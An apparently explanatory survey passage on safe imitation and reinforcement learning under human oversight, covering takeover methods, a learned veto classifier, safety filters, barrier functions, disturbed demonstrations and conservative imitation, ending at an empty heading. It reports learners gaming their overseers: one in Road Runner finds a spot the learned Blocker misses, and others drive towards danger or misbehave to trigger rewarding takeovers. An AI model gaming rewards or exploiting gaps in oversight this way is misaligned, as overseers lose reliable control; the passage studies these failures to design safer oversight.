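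To check the threshold, Kelly and colleagues ran the finished policy in simulation from starting states above and below it, all drawn from the same range of positions, headings and speeds. The policy had 0.6 collisions and 0.6 road departures per kilometre when it started below the threshold, and 7.5 collisions and 12.1 departures per kilometre when it started above.

The threshold did not control the car in these experiments. Kelly and colleagues suggest using it after training, to decide when the learned policy should hand control to a more cautious controller. The threshold is an average, which may be too high for that purpose. If the logged doubt values lie evenly around their mean, half of the takeovers late in training happened when doubt was below the threshold, so a switch with this setting would not have triggered for them.

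### Vetoes, and a classifier that learns them

When a human blocks a dangerous action, a program can learn from the example without the damage being done. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) train one program to imitate the human's vetoes. A separate program learns the task by reinforcement learning, which means it tries actions and learns from a numerical reward which ones work, rather than copying a human player.

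At each step, the human sees the state and the learner's proposed action. If the action is unacceptable, the human substitutes a safe one and the learner receives a penalty. The computer labels each state and proposed action as blocked or allowed, and stores them to train a neural network called the Blocker. When the Blocker does well on examples held back from training, it replaces the human permanently. Unlike a shield or a barrier function, this method does not require the designer to write down a rule. Because allowing a dangerous action is worse than blocking a safe one, the Blocker starts out very strict, and the designer relaxes it only enough for the learner to make progress.

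Saunders and colleagues tried this on three Atari video games, forbidding one event in each. They call these events catastrophes, although resetting the game undoes them. Two of the researchers acted as overseers for about four and a half hours with the game slowed down, and the Blocker then replaced them for 12 to 24 hours at full speed.

| Game | Forbidden event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes near the bottom of the screen | None occurred |
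| Space Invaders | The player shoots its own barriers | None occurred |
| Road Runner | The player dies on Level 1 | One death per 10,000 frames, against one per 200 without oversight |

Without oversight, the learner caused more than 10,000 forbidden events in each game. Oversight did not stop it from learning to play Pong and Space Invaders well.

A learner that received only the penalty, with no veto, never stopped causing the events. In Pong, it gradually forgot what it had learned about the forbidden zone as training continued, and had to re-enter the zone to relearn it. Even with the Blocker in place, a learner that had mastered Pong tried to enter the zone about once every 80 episodes. These attempts ended only when Saunders and colleagues stopped its training and made it always choose its most probable action. The Blocker therefore has to stay in place as long as the learner is still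 learning.

The Road Runner result shows how a learned veto can fail. A player can score more by repeating Level 1 than by struggling through Level 2, so learners learn to die at the right moment. An early Blocker kept deaths rare for most of the first 16 million frames. The learner then learned to wait in the top right corner of the screen for the coyote to kill it. The Blocker failed to prevent this, presumably because the position looked unlike its training examples. A learner that only imitates is not trained to increase its score, so training would not push it towards such gaps in the Blocker's coverage, although it could still reach one by accident.

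### The hours of watching

Saunders and colleagues estimate the human's time as

time per observation × observations per forbidden attempt × forbidden attempts needed.

In Pong, the human took 0.8 seconds per observation, the learner attempted a forbidden action once every 166 observations, and the Blocker needed 120 such attempts as examples, so the human had to watch for about 4.4 hours. Once the learner had mostly learned to avoid the zone, attempts became as rare as one in 100,000 observations. If they had been that rare from the start, collecting 120 examples would have taken about 110 days of continuous watching. Saunders and colleagues estimate at least a year for Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and ledges to fall from, because a learner may need 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with ledges.

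Training the Blocker therefore takes more human time when the learner rarely tries forbidden actions. Saunders and colleagues propose using learners that try these actions early, while the human is there to block them. They also propose calling the human only near danger or in unfamiliar places. They tested neither idea.

Their experiments include only events that a last-moment action can prevent. Losing a point in Pong is different, because the decisive mistake may come hundreds of frames earlier. Similarly, blocking the last steering command does not help a car that entered an icy bend too fast.

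### Violations counted during training

Like HG-DAgger, three driving methods let a human take over, but they learn more from the takeovers. All three combine imitation with reinforcement learning, so their results do not isolate the effect of letting the human decide when to take over.

*Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization* (EGPO; Peng, Li and colleagues, 2021) uses a trained program as the expert in its main experiments. The expert takes over when the learner proposes an action that the expert would be very unlikely to choose. The learner gets a reward for progress along the road, learns to value the expert's actions above its own when the expert takes over, and has to keep takeovers below a limit. With this limit, the learner succeeded in 85% of tests on new roads, compared with 86% for the expert. Without it, the learner drove straight for the edge of the road, because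 the expert's driving after each takeover earned the learner a high reward, and it failed every test when driving without the expert.

In *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, Li, Peng and Zhou (2022) trained a driving policy without a driving reward, while a human at a steering wheel could take over. Their method, HACO, learns a value for each action and ranks the human's action above the one it replaced. It also penalizes the learner for causing a takeover. When the human does not step in, it encourages the learner to try varied actions.

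The table gives results from the human trials and from two methods without a human overseer. A violation is a collision with a vehicle or an obstacle such as a traffic cone. IWR (Intervention Weighted Regression) is an imitation method that gives extra weight to data from takeovers. SAC is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, used here with a penalty for collisions.

| Method | Violations in training | Total steps | Human steps | Final success alone |
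|---|---|---|---|---|
| EGPO with a human, one map | 6 | 15,000 | A small part | 90% |
| HACO | 30 | 30,000 | 8,316 | 83% |
| IWR | 77 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 64% |
| HG-DAgger | 38 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 4% |
| Behaviour cloning | None by the learner | 36,000 | 36,000 | 1% |
| SAC, no human | 2,768 | 1,000,000 | 0 | 82% |

The EGPO trial used a single map, while the other rows come from Li and colleagues' harder test on roads the learner had not seen. Each of their human experiments had one participant. They ran HACO three times but IWR and HG-DAgger only once, and the human steps listed for those two are the total human budget they reported. They attribute HG-DAgger's poor result to its equal weighting of all data, which lets ordinary driving outweigh the few important corrections.

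HACO reached about the same success as SAC with roughly 90 times fewer violations, mostly because its training was shorter. Per 1,000 steps, HACO had 1.0 violations and SAC had 2.8, although SAC's average includes a long period of more skilled driving at the end. HACO's training took about 50 minutes, so the car had a collision roughly every 100 seconds, even with a human's hands on the wheel. That rate is acceptable in simulation but not on a public road.

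HACO's learner also drove too cautiously. The human usually intervened by slowing the car down, so the learner did the same and often yielded at junctions when it didn't need to.

*Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (Peng, Mo and colleagues, 2025) simplifies the learning rule. When the human takes over, the computer records both the human's action and the learner's action it replaced, and trains a value network towards +1 for the human's and −1 for the learner's. At other steps, an action's value is slightly less than that of the best action available in the next state. With a discount of 0.99 per step, an action that leads in ten steps to a correction valued at 1 has a value of about 0.90. A few takeovers therefore also shape how the learner acts in the steps before them.

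A seemingly simpler method is to give the learner a reward of 1 for every step the human drives. In a preliminary experiment by Peng and colleagues, a learner trained this way learned nothing useful, because it could collect the reward by misbehaving until the human took over. They report that learners using value propagation learned much faster than those using ordinary reinforcement learning in grid puzzles, two driving simulators and the video game Grand Theft Auto V.

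### Correcting large robot models

Robot developers now use human takeovers to correct vision-language-action models, the kind of large policy that TimelyDAgger trains. In *DeMaVLA*, Su, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained one to fold laundry with two arms, starting with about 5,000 hours of recorded two-armed work. The robot then folded clothes while an operator watched and took over whenever it became unsafe, unstable or clearly inefficient. As in HG-DAgger, they added only the operator's actions to the training data.

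The 37 hours of folding data comprised 21.9 hours on shirts, 8.4 on skirts, 3.7 on trousers and 3.0 on towels. Su and colleagues collected the data in that order and attribute the decline to skills carried over from earlier garments. After training, the robot had to take a crumpled item from a basket, spread it out and fold it within five minutes. It succeeded in 92.5% of 80 attempts, compared with 76.3% for π0, an existing model fine-tuned for the same tasks. The largest difference was on towels, with success rates of 100% and 55%.

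The two models also differ in design and in their earlier training, so the comparison does not show how much the corrections helped. The earlier training clearly mattered, because success on shirts rose from 55% after 500 hours of it to 100% after 5,000 hours, with the same shirt-folding data added afterwards in both cases. The results do not include the number of failures during training. A typical failure in this task is a garment falling off the table.

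Su and colleagues suggest using the takeover rate to judge whether the robot needs more correction. This rate falls when the robot improves, but also when the operator pays less attention.

Some newer systems try to reduce the operator's workload. *UniIntervene++* (2026) notes that people in earlier systems still had to watch the robot, decide when to step in and supply the correction. It gives these jobs to a second learned program and keeps the human as a last safeguard. That program needs the same scrutiny as any other learned gate.

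### Slow, tired and mistaken experts

Reaction time limits all these methods. In the one second a driver needs to react, a car travels 5 metres at 5 metres per second, but 30 metres at motorway speed. Kelly and colleagues say that HG-DAgger is unsuitable where a human cannot quickly recognise danger and respond. A veto requires even more time, because the machine has to wait for the human's decision before acting, which a car at speed cannot do.

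A late takeover also produces misleading data. Suppose the learner drifts towards a cone, then starts to steer away just as the human grabs the wheel. The takeover then counts against a correct action. HACO deals with this by comparing the directions of the learner's and human's actions, with a cost of 1 minus their cosine similarity. If both steer right, the cost is close to 0, and if one steers right and the other left, it can reach 2. When Li and colleagues used a fixed cost of 1 instead, the learner stayed at its starting point and never completed a drive, though they ran this test with little repetition. Cosine similarity ignores the size of an action, however, so HACO's cost does not penalise a learner that only touches the brake when the human brakes hard.

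Methods that treat the human's silence as approval can also count bad actions as approved when the human reacts late. Value propagation stores the steps before a takeover as acceptable, and Peng and colleagues do not explicitly model the human's delay. At five decisions per second, a one-second delay mislabels about five bad actions.

There is less evidence on fatigue. Li and colleagues argue that frequent demands exhaust people and lead to late or wrong corrections, but they did not measure this. They kept sessions to about an hour, with at least three hours' rest afterwards. The penalty on takeovers reduced the human's share of the driving as training went on, but the human still had to watch just as much. When the human made fewer, longer takeovers, HACO's final success rate fell from 83% to 40%, so LazyDAgger's longer takeovers may suit some learning methods better than others.

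People also give inconsistent answers. *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics based on Simulations* (2022) points out that humans act on memory as well as on what they currently see, so they may respond differently when the same state recurs. Some errors can be fixed quickly. After the early Blocker failed in Road Runner, Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting labels among its 20,000 training frames. The retrained Blocker allowed one death per 10,000 frames instead of one per 500.

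HG-DAgger aims to avoid poor labels by giving the human uninterrupted control, but during a long takeover the human may move the machine far from the states the learner would reach. Wang and Kantor (2026) note in *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* that force feedback can help people stay closer to those states but requires more labour. Their alternative works on the recordings instead. It estimates the learner's typical errors, shifts the recorded states by similar amounts and adds actions that lead back to the expert's path. In simulation, this matched the best noise level found by trial and error. The expert in those tests was a planning program, so the benefit with human recordings remains unproven.

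When the expert makes mistakes, the protection weakens in proportion. Peng and colleagues prove a bound for EGPO. Let δ be the highest probability that the expert acts unsafely at any step, and η the lowest probability the expert can give an action that the learner may still carry out. K is the largest number of actions allowed in any state, and γ is a discount that gives later failures less weight. Then

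expected discounted failures ≤ δ/(1 − γ) × (1 + 1/η + γK/(1 − γ)).

Halving the expert's error rate halves the bound, but the bound is loose. With δ = 0.0001, γ = 0.99, η = 0.05 and K = 3, it allows about 3.2 failures, while the corresponding limit for the expert alone is 0.01. The proof also assumes that the learner's probability for an action never exceeds 1. This is true for discrete actions, but a probability density over steering angles can exceed 1, so the proof does not cover the continuous steering in the experiments.

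When Peng and colleagues replaced the expert program with weaker versions that completed only 60% or 30% of drives, violations during training increased and the resulting learner was worse. RLIF, a method described in *UniIntervene++*, relaxes the need for a skilled expert by treating the start of a takeover as a penalty. The learner can then benefit from a person who recognises trouble but corrects it badly, although the bad correction could still damage the machine.

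## Explicit safety constraints and disturbed demonstrations

A designer can list the forbidden states in advance, as a failure set, and have a program keep the learner out of them instead of relying on a human to spot danger. The learner may then act differently from the expert, as long as it avoids those states.

### When failure becomes unavoidable

A safety check has to cover more than the next state, because a moving machine can be outside the failure set but already unable to avoid entering it. A car approaching a wall at 20 metres per second, with maximum braking of 8 metres per second squared, needs 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop. At 30 metres from the wall, it can stop with 5 metres to spare. At 20 metres, it is still outside the failure set, but even under full braking it will hit the wall at about 9 metres per second.

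*SAFE-GIL* (Ciftci, Chiu and colleagues, 2024) calls the states from which failure is unavoidable the *backward reachable tube*. The remaining states form the *safe set*. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (Cao and Borrelli, 2026) defines the safe set as one where every state has an available action that leads to another state in the set, so a controller that starts in the set and always chooses such an action never fails.

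The car's safe set contains the states where the margin h, the distance to the wall minus the stopping distance, is at least zero. The margin is 5 metres in the first case above and −5 metres in the second. For machines with more complicated motion, *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability* computes a similar margin numerically. For each state, this margin measures how close the machine will come to the failure set under the best control and the worst disturbance. Ciftci and colleagues computed it in about 17 seconds for a wheeled robot with three state variables, using a grid with 101 values of each, or about a million cells. A six-variable grid of the same fineness would have about a trillion cells, so for a drone they trained a neural network to approximate the margin.

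### Filtering the learner's actions

A safety filter, or shield, checks each of the learner's actions before the machine carries it out:

```
Safety filter, in state s
    a ← learner(s)
    predict the next state from s and a, using a model of the dynamics
    if the predicted state is in the safe set
        execute a
    else
        execute the permitted action nearest to a
```

Suppose the car is 30 metres from the wall and the learner proposes to accelerate at 3 metres per second squared. After one step of 0.2 seconds, the car would be 25.9 metres from the wall but need 26.5 metres to stop, so the filter rejects the action. The strongest acceleration that leaves enough room is about 1.9 metres per second squared, and the filter executes that instead. The car then has exactly its stopping distance left, so the filter has to brake fully from the next step onwards.

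A *barrier function* avoids such late and harsh interventions by limiting how fast the margin can shrink. In the discrete-time form that Vishwakarma, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation*, use, the simplest version of the condition is

h(next state) ≥ (1 − γ) × h(current state),

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 1, this is the rule above. With γ = 0.2, a margin of 5 metres may shrink to no less than 4 metres in one step, so the filter already makes the car brake at about 5.9 metres per second squared.

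The guarantee follows by induction. If the car starts in the safe set and every action leads to another state in the set, it never hits the wall. The guarantee requires a correct model of the dynamics, a complete failure set, an accurate estimate of the current state and a safe starting point. If the car starts 20 metres from the wall, the filter has no permitted action to choose.

Ciftci and colleagues tested filters in cases where these conditions fail. They added a filter to a cloned policy that flew a small drone between obstacles. The drone had no collisions in the easiest layout but collided in 40% of flights in a harder one. The filter was based on a model in which the drone could tilt instantly, while the real drone responded with a delay. In a simulation without the delay, the filter kept the drone safe. In another test, a filter that received a simulated aircraft's true position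 kept it on a runway, but one that estimated the position from camera images intervened too rarely and too late. Even with 10,000 extra images to train the estimator, the aircraft left the runway only slightly less often than with no filter.

A filter does not correct the underlying policy either. In one flight, the filter kept the drone from hitting the first obstacles, but the policy could not return to its task. The drone swung across to the other side of the test area until the filter had to intervene again. Cao and Borrelli point out that the guarantee covers only the filtered actions, so the filter has to stay in place after training. Frequent overrides can also disrupt learning. In a reinforcement learning experiment in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026), training gradually diverged when a safe controller kept taking over, probably because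 the data switched abruptly between two styles of control.

### Violations during training

Cao and Borrelli use the filter to train a policy that can later drive without it. Their learner imitates a planning program that races a simulated car. This expert is fast, but it broke the limits on position and heading in 31 of 120 test episodes. Filtering the expert's actions removed all violations and made laps only 1% slower. But a learner that cloned the filtered expert still broke the limits in 6.7% of episodes, because its own errors took it to states where it had no safe example to follow.

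The method alternates an ordinary imitation step with several safety steps. In a safety step, the filter finds the permitted action nearest to the learner's, and training moves the learner's action towards it. The finished policy broke the limits in 1.0% of episodes, compared with 15.3% for a learner trained without safety steps. The two had similar lap times.

Training itself was unsafe. Cao and Borrelli tested the learner without a filter from ten starting points after every ten rounds of training. Before round 90 of 300, nearly every test episode broke the limits with every method. The new method had no violations after round 230. Learners trained with the two largest fixed penalties for violations still had average violation rates of 26 to 27% after round 200.

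On a real car, a designer could leave the filter on while collecting data, but this might remove part of the benefit. Cao and Borrelli trace the improvement to the states the learner visited during training. They trained new policies from scratch on the collected data, without safety steps. Policies trained on data from their method had violations in 3.6% of episodes, compared with 31% for those trained on ordinary DAgger data. The experiment does not show whether a filtered learner would have collected equally useful data.

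### When nobody can write the constraint down

A designer who cannot specify the failure set may try to infer it from demonstrations. Vishwakarma and colleagues train a barrier function to be positive in states the expert visited and negative in states the learner visited. This assumes that everything the expert does is safe and everything the learner does is unsafe. In a simulated maze, the method made collisions rarer as learning went on but did not eliminate them.

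They then tested the policies on a physical robot that had to get past obstacles. The version that used the barrier function to plan ahead had no collisions in 20 trials and reached its goal in 13. The same planner without a barrier function collided in six trials and never reached the goal. A version with a barrier function but no planner also had no collisions but reached the goal only once, so its lack of collisions is weak evidence that it can do the task safely.

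The assumption that the learner's states are unsafe is often wrong. Vishwakarma and colleagues acknowledge that their method may suppress safe behaviour that the demonstrations rarely show. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) describes a similar effect, in which the learned constraint correctly marked an obstacle as unsafe but also marked open space further away, because the expert's paths were all close to the obstacle. A constraint learned only from demonstrations therefore depends partly on how closely behaviour resembles the expert's.

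### Asking whether an action is safe

A learner can get better information by asking a person which actions are safe. *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022) presents SABRE, an algorithm that does this and never takes an unsafe action, even in training. SABRE learns its task from a reward instead of an expert's actions, but the safety argument does not depend on the reward. The person answers only between episodes, and so does not have to watch the learner as a human with a veto would.

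SABRE keeps every safety rule that is consistent with the labels so far. The learner may use only policies that all of these rules classify as safe, plus one policy that the designer already knows is safe. After an episode, SABRE requests a label for an action in a visited state only if some of the remaining rules classify the action as safe and others as unsafe.

Suppose a cleaning robot has to learn how close to a staircase it can safely roll forward. Its owner has said that moving forward 10 centimetres is safe at 80 centimetres from the edge and unsafe at 20. The threshold could be anywhere in between, so the robot may move from 80 to 70 centimetres, but there it has to stop or turn back. After the episode, it asks about moving forward from 70 centimetres. If the owner says this is safe, it can go as far as 60 next time.

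Waiting for such questions to come up by chance could take a very long time. SABRE therefore rewards the learner for reaching states where the rules disagree, while restricting it to policies known to be safe. It keeps the set of permitted policies fixed while it collects a batch of labels, then enlarges the set and repeats the process. It needs H rounds, because each round extends the robot's knowledge of what is safe by at least one step of the episode.

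The guarantee that the learner never acts unsafely rests on three assumptions:

- The true safety rule is among those the algorithm considers.
- The designer knows one policy that is always safe, such as standing still.
- The person's labels are always correct.

One wrong label can break it. If the owner mistakenly says that moving forward is safe at 5 centimetres, the robot discards every rule with a higher threshold, including the true one. It will then drive over the edge without asking.

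Safety labels also have to account for failures that an action makes unavoidable later. If a person labels an action safe whenever nothing breaks during that step, accelerating towards a wall 30 metres away counts as safe, even though the car can then no longer avoid crashing. A moving car has no safe fallback as simple as that of a robot vacuum cleaner, which can just stand still.

To limit the number of questions, Bennett and colleagues need further assumptions. The reinforcement learning method must be able to find a nearly optimal policy for any reward. The safety rules must have a finite VC dimension v, and their disagreement coefficient must be at most some finite number D. A limited number of policies, P, must together cover the states that any safe policy can reach. The number of labels is then, up to constants and smaller logarithmic factors, at most

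A × H² × P × D² × v × log(1/ε) × log(1/δ).

A is the number of actions, ε is the accepted shortfall from the best safe policy, and δ is the accepted probability of missing that target. Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.001 triples log(1/ε). The number of episodes grows at least in proportion to H⁴/ε, so the same change multiplies it by at least 100. Greater precision therefore increases the machine's time much more than the person's.

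Bennett and colleagues tested SABRE on a small artificial problem with four actions and five steps per episode. In five runs of 7,000 episodes each, the learner took no unsafe actions and needed labels for about 0.2% of the state–action pairs it met. Its final reward was about the same as that of a standard method that took many unsafe actions. The safety rule in this test was linear, as the algorithm assumed. Bennett and colleagues call the need for a correctly specified set of rules a major limitation. A rule for camera images is much harder to specify.

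### Adding noise to the expert's actions

The methods so far restrict what the learner does while it is in control. A designer can also let only the expert act during data collection, but ordinary demonstrations then lack examples of recovery. DAgger gets these examples from the learner's mistakes. *DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) instead adds random noise to the expert's actions, as LazyDAgger does, so the expert has to show how to correct the resulting deviations.

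The noise should resemble the errors the finished learner will make, but nobody knows these until training is over. DART estimates them in rounds. It trains a policy on the demonstrations so far and compares the learner's action with the expert's in each recorded state. From the differences, it computes a covariance matrix C, which describes how large the errors are and which ones tend to occur together. If the learner usually steers left when it brakes, the noise in the next round will too. The covariance of the new noise is

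α / (H × trace of C) × C.

The trace is the sum of the error variances, and α is the designer's estimate of the finished policy's total squared error over an episode. For example, suppose the squared errors average 4 for steering and 1 for the throttle, on a common scale. If the designer expects the finished policy's squared errors to be three times as large, α is 15H and the noise variances become 12 and 3.

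Laskey and colleagues also bound the covariate shift. If each step's loss lies between 0 and 1, the learner's total loss on its own episodes differs from its loss on the noisy demonstrations by at most H × √(KL/2), where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the two distributions of episodes differ. With a noiseless expert, KL is infinite if the learner makes any error, and they argue that noise makes it finite. Showing that KL is finite is a weak result, because the difference can never exceed H, so the bound is informative only when KL is below 2.

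The experiments provide stronger evidence. On a simulated humanoid, the disturbed expert earned only 5% less reward than usual during data collection, while the policies DAgger ran earned over 80% less. Both methods' final policies were about equally good. The shape of the noise matters, since noise of equal size in every direction worked badly.

In a physical test, four people taught a robot to push food packages aside and reach a mustard bottle in a cupboard. Each gave ten normal demonstrations and then 30 more with each method. The cloned policies succeeded in 49% of attempts. DART's policies succeeded in 79% with noise set for three times the measured error, but in only 72% with noise set for six times the error. Laskey and colleagues suggest that the stronger noise may have been too much for the human experts.

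### Steering the expert towards danger

DART's noise produces the learner's typical errors, which may rarely bring the machine close to a hazard. SAFE-GIL, developed by Ciftci and colleagues, deliberately pushes the machine towards the failure set. At each step, it draws a random limit on the size of the disturbance. It then uses the margin from the reachability calculation to find which disturbance within that limit brings the machine closest to failure. The machine executes the expert's action plus this disturbance, but the label is the expert's action alone.

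A deliberate disturbance can push a robot much further off course than random noise, because random errors tend to cancel. A hundred independent steering errors of one degree typically add up to about ten degrees, whereas a hundred errors in the same direction add up to a hundred. In tests with a simulated wheeled robot, SAFE-GIL produced a safer final policy than ordinary cloning, but DART and two simpler kinds of random noise did not. The table shows the effect of changing the largest permitted disturbance, which is given as a share of the robot's steering range. Cost is the expert's own measure of performance over collision-free runs, and lower is better.

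| Largest disturbance | Collision rate of the finished policy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19% | 2,975 |
| 40% | 11% | 3,089 |
| 60% | 7% | 3,156 |

Larger disturbances made the policy safer, but slightly worse at its task because more of the training data came from emergencies. The aircraft left the simulated runway in 66% of tests at a disturbance limit of 0.1, 63% at 0.3, and only 11% at 0.5.

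With the physical drone, a human expert gave five demonstrations while the system disturbed the flight. The resulting policy had no collisions in 20 test flights over four obstacle layouts, two of which were new to it. A policy cloned from undisturbed demonstrations collided in 11 of 20 flights. SAFE-GIL's reachability calculation used the same simplified model that had caused the filter to fail. A wrong model makes SAFE-GIL's disturbances less well aimed, but the data can still be useful, while a filter with a wrong model may allow a collision.

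### Is the disturbance itself safe?

SAFE-GIL's collision rates measure failures of the finished policy, not of the disturbed expert. Ciftci and colleagues warn that the expert may fail to recover if the disturbance is too large. The computed safe set does not rule this out, because it assumes a controller that responds perfectly. A human who takes one second to react travels 20 metres before braking, and so needs 45 metres to stop instead of 25. If a disturbance leaves the car 30 metres from the wall, an ideal controller can stop in time but the human cannot.

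DART adds noise without regard to nearby hazards. Normally distributed noise has no upper limit. In an episode of 1,000 steps, it exceeds three standard deviations about 2.7 times on average, and one of those times could be beside a cliff. Disturbing the steering wheel may also make a driver overcorrect, as Kelly and colleagues describe in pilots.

Ciftci and colleagues suggest running a safety filter during data collection to catch failures that the expert cannot handle. The filter should check the sum of the expert's action and the disturbance, and the safe set should allow for the expert's reaction time. When the filter intervenes, the expert's intended action may have been too late or too weak, so the designer should check that action before using it as a training label.

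A filter may be practical during data collection even if the finished policy cannot use one. In the runway test, the expert received the aircraft's exact position, while the finished policy had only camera images. But the filter needs a good model, and few designers would want to test that model by putting a real vehicle in danger.

### Adding the noise afterwards

Policy-Calibrated DAgger adds noise to the recordings instead of disturbing the expert. Wang and Kantor designed it for policies that generate actions by gradually removing noise from a random starting point. They find the shape of the policy's errors by comparing its actions with the expert's in recorded states. To find the size of the errors, they run the policy in a simulator while pulling it part of the way back towards the recorded path. They repeat this with 13 strengths of pull and extrapolate to how far the policy would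 drift without any pull.

The method then shifts recorded states by errors of this size and adds smooth paths back to the recording. It limits the speed and acceleration of these paths, but this does not guarantee that they avoid obstacles. For policies that use images, it changes only the recorded joint positions and keeps the original image, so the two no longer match exactly.

Wang and Kantor compared the method with HG-DAgger using the same expert interventions. In a simulated task where a three-jointed arm moved in a plane to reach past obstacles, the added data raised the success rate by an average of 2.8 percentage points over five rounds. The best noise level fell as the policy improved, from between 8 and 16 units in the first round to between 2 and 4 by the fourth, so a level fixed at the start would soon have been too high. In a more realistic simulation of an arm reaching for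 an engine lever, the success rate after the first round was 69% with the added noise and 57% without it. After the second round, it was 63% with the noise and 58% without it, with a standard error of four to five points on each figure.

Although the expert works undisturbed, the learner still acts between interventions and can cause damage. In the engine task, most failures were collisions within the first second of an episode, which left the expert little time to intervene. Disturbed demonstrations would avoid those collisions during data collection because the learner would not yet be in control.

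## Acting only where plausible models of the expert agree

A safety filter protects only against failures that its designer has listed, and most of the learning methods described so far also rely on resets. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) presents a method that needs neither the list nor resets. The learner keeps many models of the expert, acts alone only to the extent that the plausible ones agree, and otherwise lets the expert act. The aim is that any event that would be unlikely with the expert in control stays unlikely with the learner in control.

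Cohen and colleagues give the example of a sales representative who deals with clients by email to illustrate a run without resets. Nobody can restart a relationship with a real client, and no simulator could anticipate everything clients might need. Situations may not recur, so the learner treats the whole history as its state. The environment may be random and may change over time, but the learner only has to predict the expert.

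The expert may be random too. The only assumption is that the expert's policy belongs to a known *countable* class, meaning one whose members could be put in a numbered list, even an endless one. For example, the class could contain every program that computes a policy in linear time. Each program's prior weight would halve with every extra bit of length, so simpler policies would start out more likely.

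### The algorithm

After each answer from the expert, the learner multiplies every model's weight by the probability the model assigned to that answer, then rescales the weights so that they sum to 1. The updated weight is the model's *posterior* weight. The weights don't change on steps where the learner acts alone.

The learner then ranks the models by weight and keeps a *top set*. A model belongs to this set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all higher-ranked models, so a smaller α gives a larger set. The learner takes each action with the smallest probability that any model in the top set assigns to it. These minimum probabilities usually sum to less than 1, and the learner queries the expert with the remaining probability, θ.

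```
Conservative imitation, after history h
    top set ← models with weight ≥ α × (own weight + weight of all models ranked higher)
    for each action a
        p(a) ← smallest probability of a in the top set
    θ ← 1 − sum of all p(a)
    with probability p(a): execute a
    with probability θ: execute expert(h) and update the weights
```

Suppose a car keeps coming to similar forks, and the learner has two models of the driver, each with weight 0.5. In model 1, the true one, the driver turns left 90% of the time, and in model 2 the driver turns left 60% of the time. With α = 0.1, both models are in the top set.

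| | Left | Right | Query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 (true) | 0.9 | 0.1 | |
| Model 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | |
| Learner acting alone | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Car's turn, queries included | 0.87 | 0.13 | |

The last row adds the driver's choices during queries. For a right turn, that is 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.13.

If the learner asks and the driver turns left, the weights become 0.6 and 0.4. After six left turns in a row, model 2's weight is about 0.08. This is below α, so model 2 leaves the top set, and the learner then copies model 1 exactly and stops asking at these forks. Until then, the learner asks at only 30% of them, so getting six answers takes about 20 forks.

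The learner can also discard the true model. The driver has a 1% chance of turning right on both of the first two queries. If that happens, model 1's weight falls to about 0.06, so only model 2 remains. The learner then stops asking and turns right at 40% of the forks from then on. A smaller α makes this mistake less likely but requires more queries. At α = 0.001, eliminating model 2 would take 18 left turns in a row.

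The rule avoids the bollard problem, in which the expert passes left or right equally often and many query scores make the learner keep asking. If both models give each side a probability of 0.5, the minimum probabilities add up to 1 and the learner does not ask. Ensembles such as EnsembleDAgger's are a rough practical version of this committee, but unlike this rule, a variance threshold does not compare the models' probabilities for whole actions.

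### Three guarantees

Let w be the prior weight of the true model and A the number of actions. The first theorem limits the queries:

expected sum of θ³ over all steps ≤ s, where s = A × α⁻³ × (24/w + 12).

Cohen and colleagues derive the cube in two steps. They first bound the squared disagreement between top models in a setting where the learner sees every outcome. In active imitation learning, the learner sees the expert's action only with probability θ, which adds one more factor of θ.

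A finite sum of cubes means queries become rare, though they may never stop. If θ were 1/√t at step t, the cubes would sum to about 2.6, but the learner would still query the expert about 2,000 times in the first million steps. The bound implies that the expected number of queries in T steps is at most s^(1/3) × T^(2/3), so the share of steps with a query tends to zero.

The second theorem concerns the mistake at the forks:

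probability that the true model stays in the top set for ever ≥ 1 − α/w.

The true model can leave the top set only if its weight falls below α. A few untypical answers can lower its weight, but the inverse of the weight does not rise on average. The chance that the weight ever falls to a hundredth of its starting value is therefore at most one in 100. With α = 0.1 and a starting weight of w = 0.5, the weight would have to fall to a fifth of its starting value, so the true model stays in the set with probability at least 80%.

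While the true model is in the top set, the learner acting alone never gives an action more probability than the expert would. Queries can add at most θ times the expert's probability, so each action is at most 1 + θ times as likely as under the expert. At the fork, for example, the right turn has probability 0.13, which is 1.3 times the driver's 0.1. These factors multiply over a run. With θ = 0.3 at each of ten forks, a particular sequence of turns could be up to about 14 times (1.3¹⁰) as likely as with the driver in control. The learner therefore has to reduce its queries for safety as well as to save the expert's time.

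The third theorem turns this into a limit on any bad event within T steps. If the event has probability p under the expert, the probability that it happens under the learner while the true model stays in the top set is at most

T²s / (ln x − 3 ln ln(1 + x^(1/3)))³, where x = T²s/(27p).

This bound shrinks towards zero as p does, but very slowly, because a rare event might occur mainly in runs with unusually many queries, where the factors of 1 + θ are largest. The theorem also requires the environment and the expert to react to an action the same way regardless of who chose it. This condition would fail if, for example, other drivers gave extra room to a car marked "computer driving".

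### Losses with no upper limit

The bounds for DAgger and behaviour cloning assume a maximum cost per step, so the total cost of an episode is at most H. That assumption hides differences between rare events. Suppose a guarantee allows the probability of any event to rise by one percentage point. This could double the risk of an event with a probability of 1%, but it could multiply the risk of a one-in-a-billion event by about ten million.

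Cohen and colleagues argue that the second change is much worse, because people keep the probability of devastating events well below 1%. If the expert would never do something, the reason may be arbitrarily good. Their theorem shows that while the true model stays in the top set, any event that is impossible under the expert is also impossible under the learner.

The protection is incomplete because the true model may leave the top set. The total probability of the event is at most the bound above plus α/w. If α/w is one in 10,000, the guarantee still allows the probability of a disaster to rise from one in a billion to one in 10,000. When losses have no upper limit, a designer has no natural point to stop reducing α.

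### The travel agency

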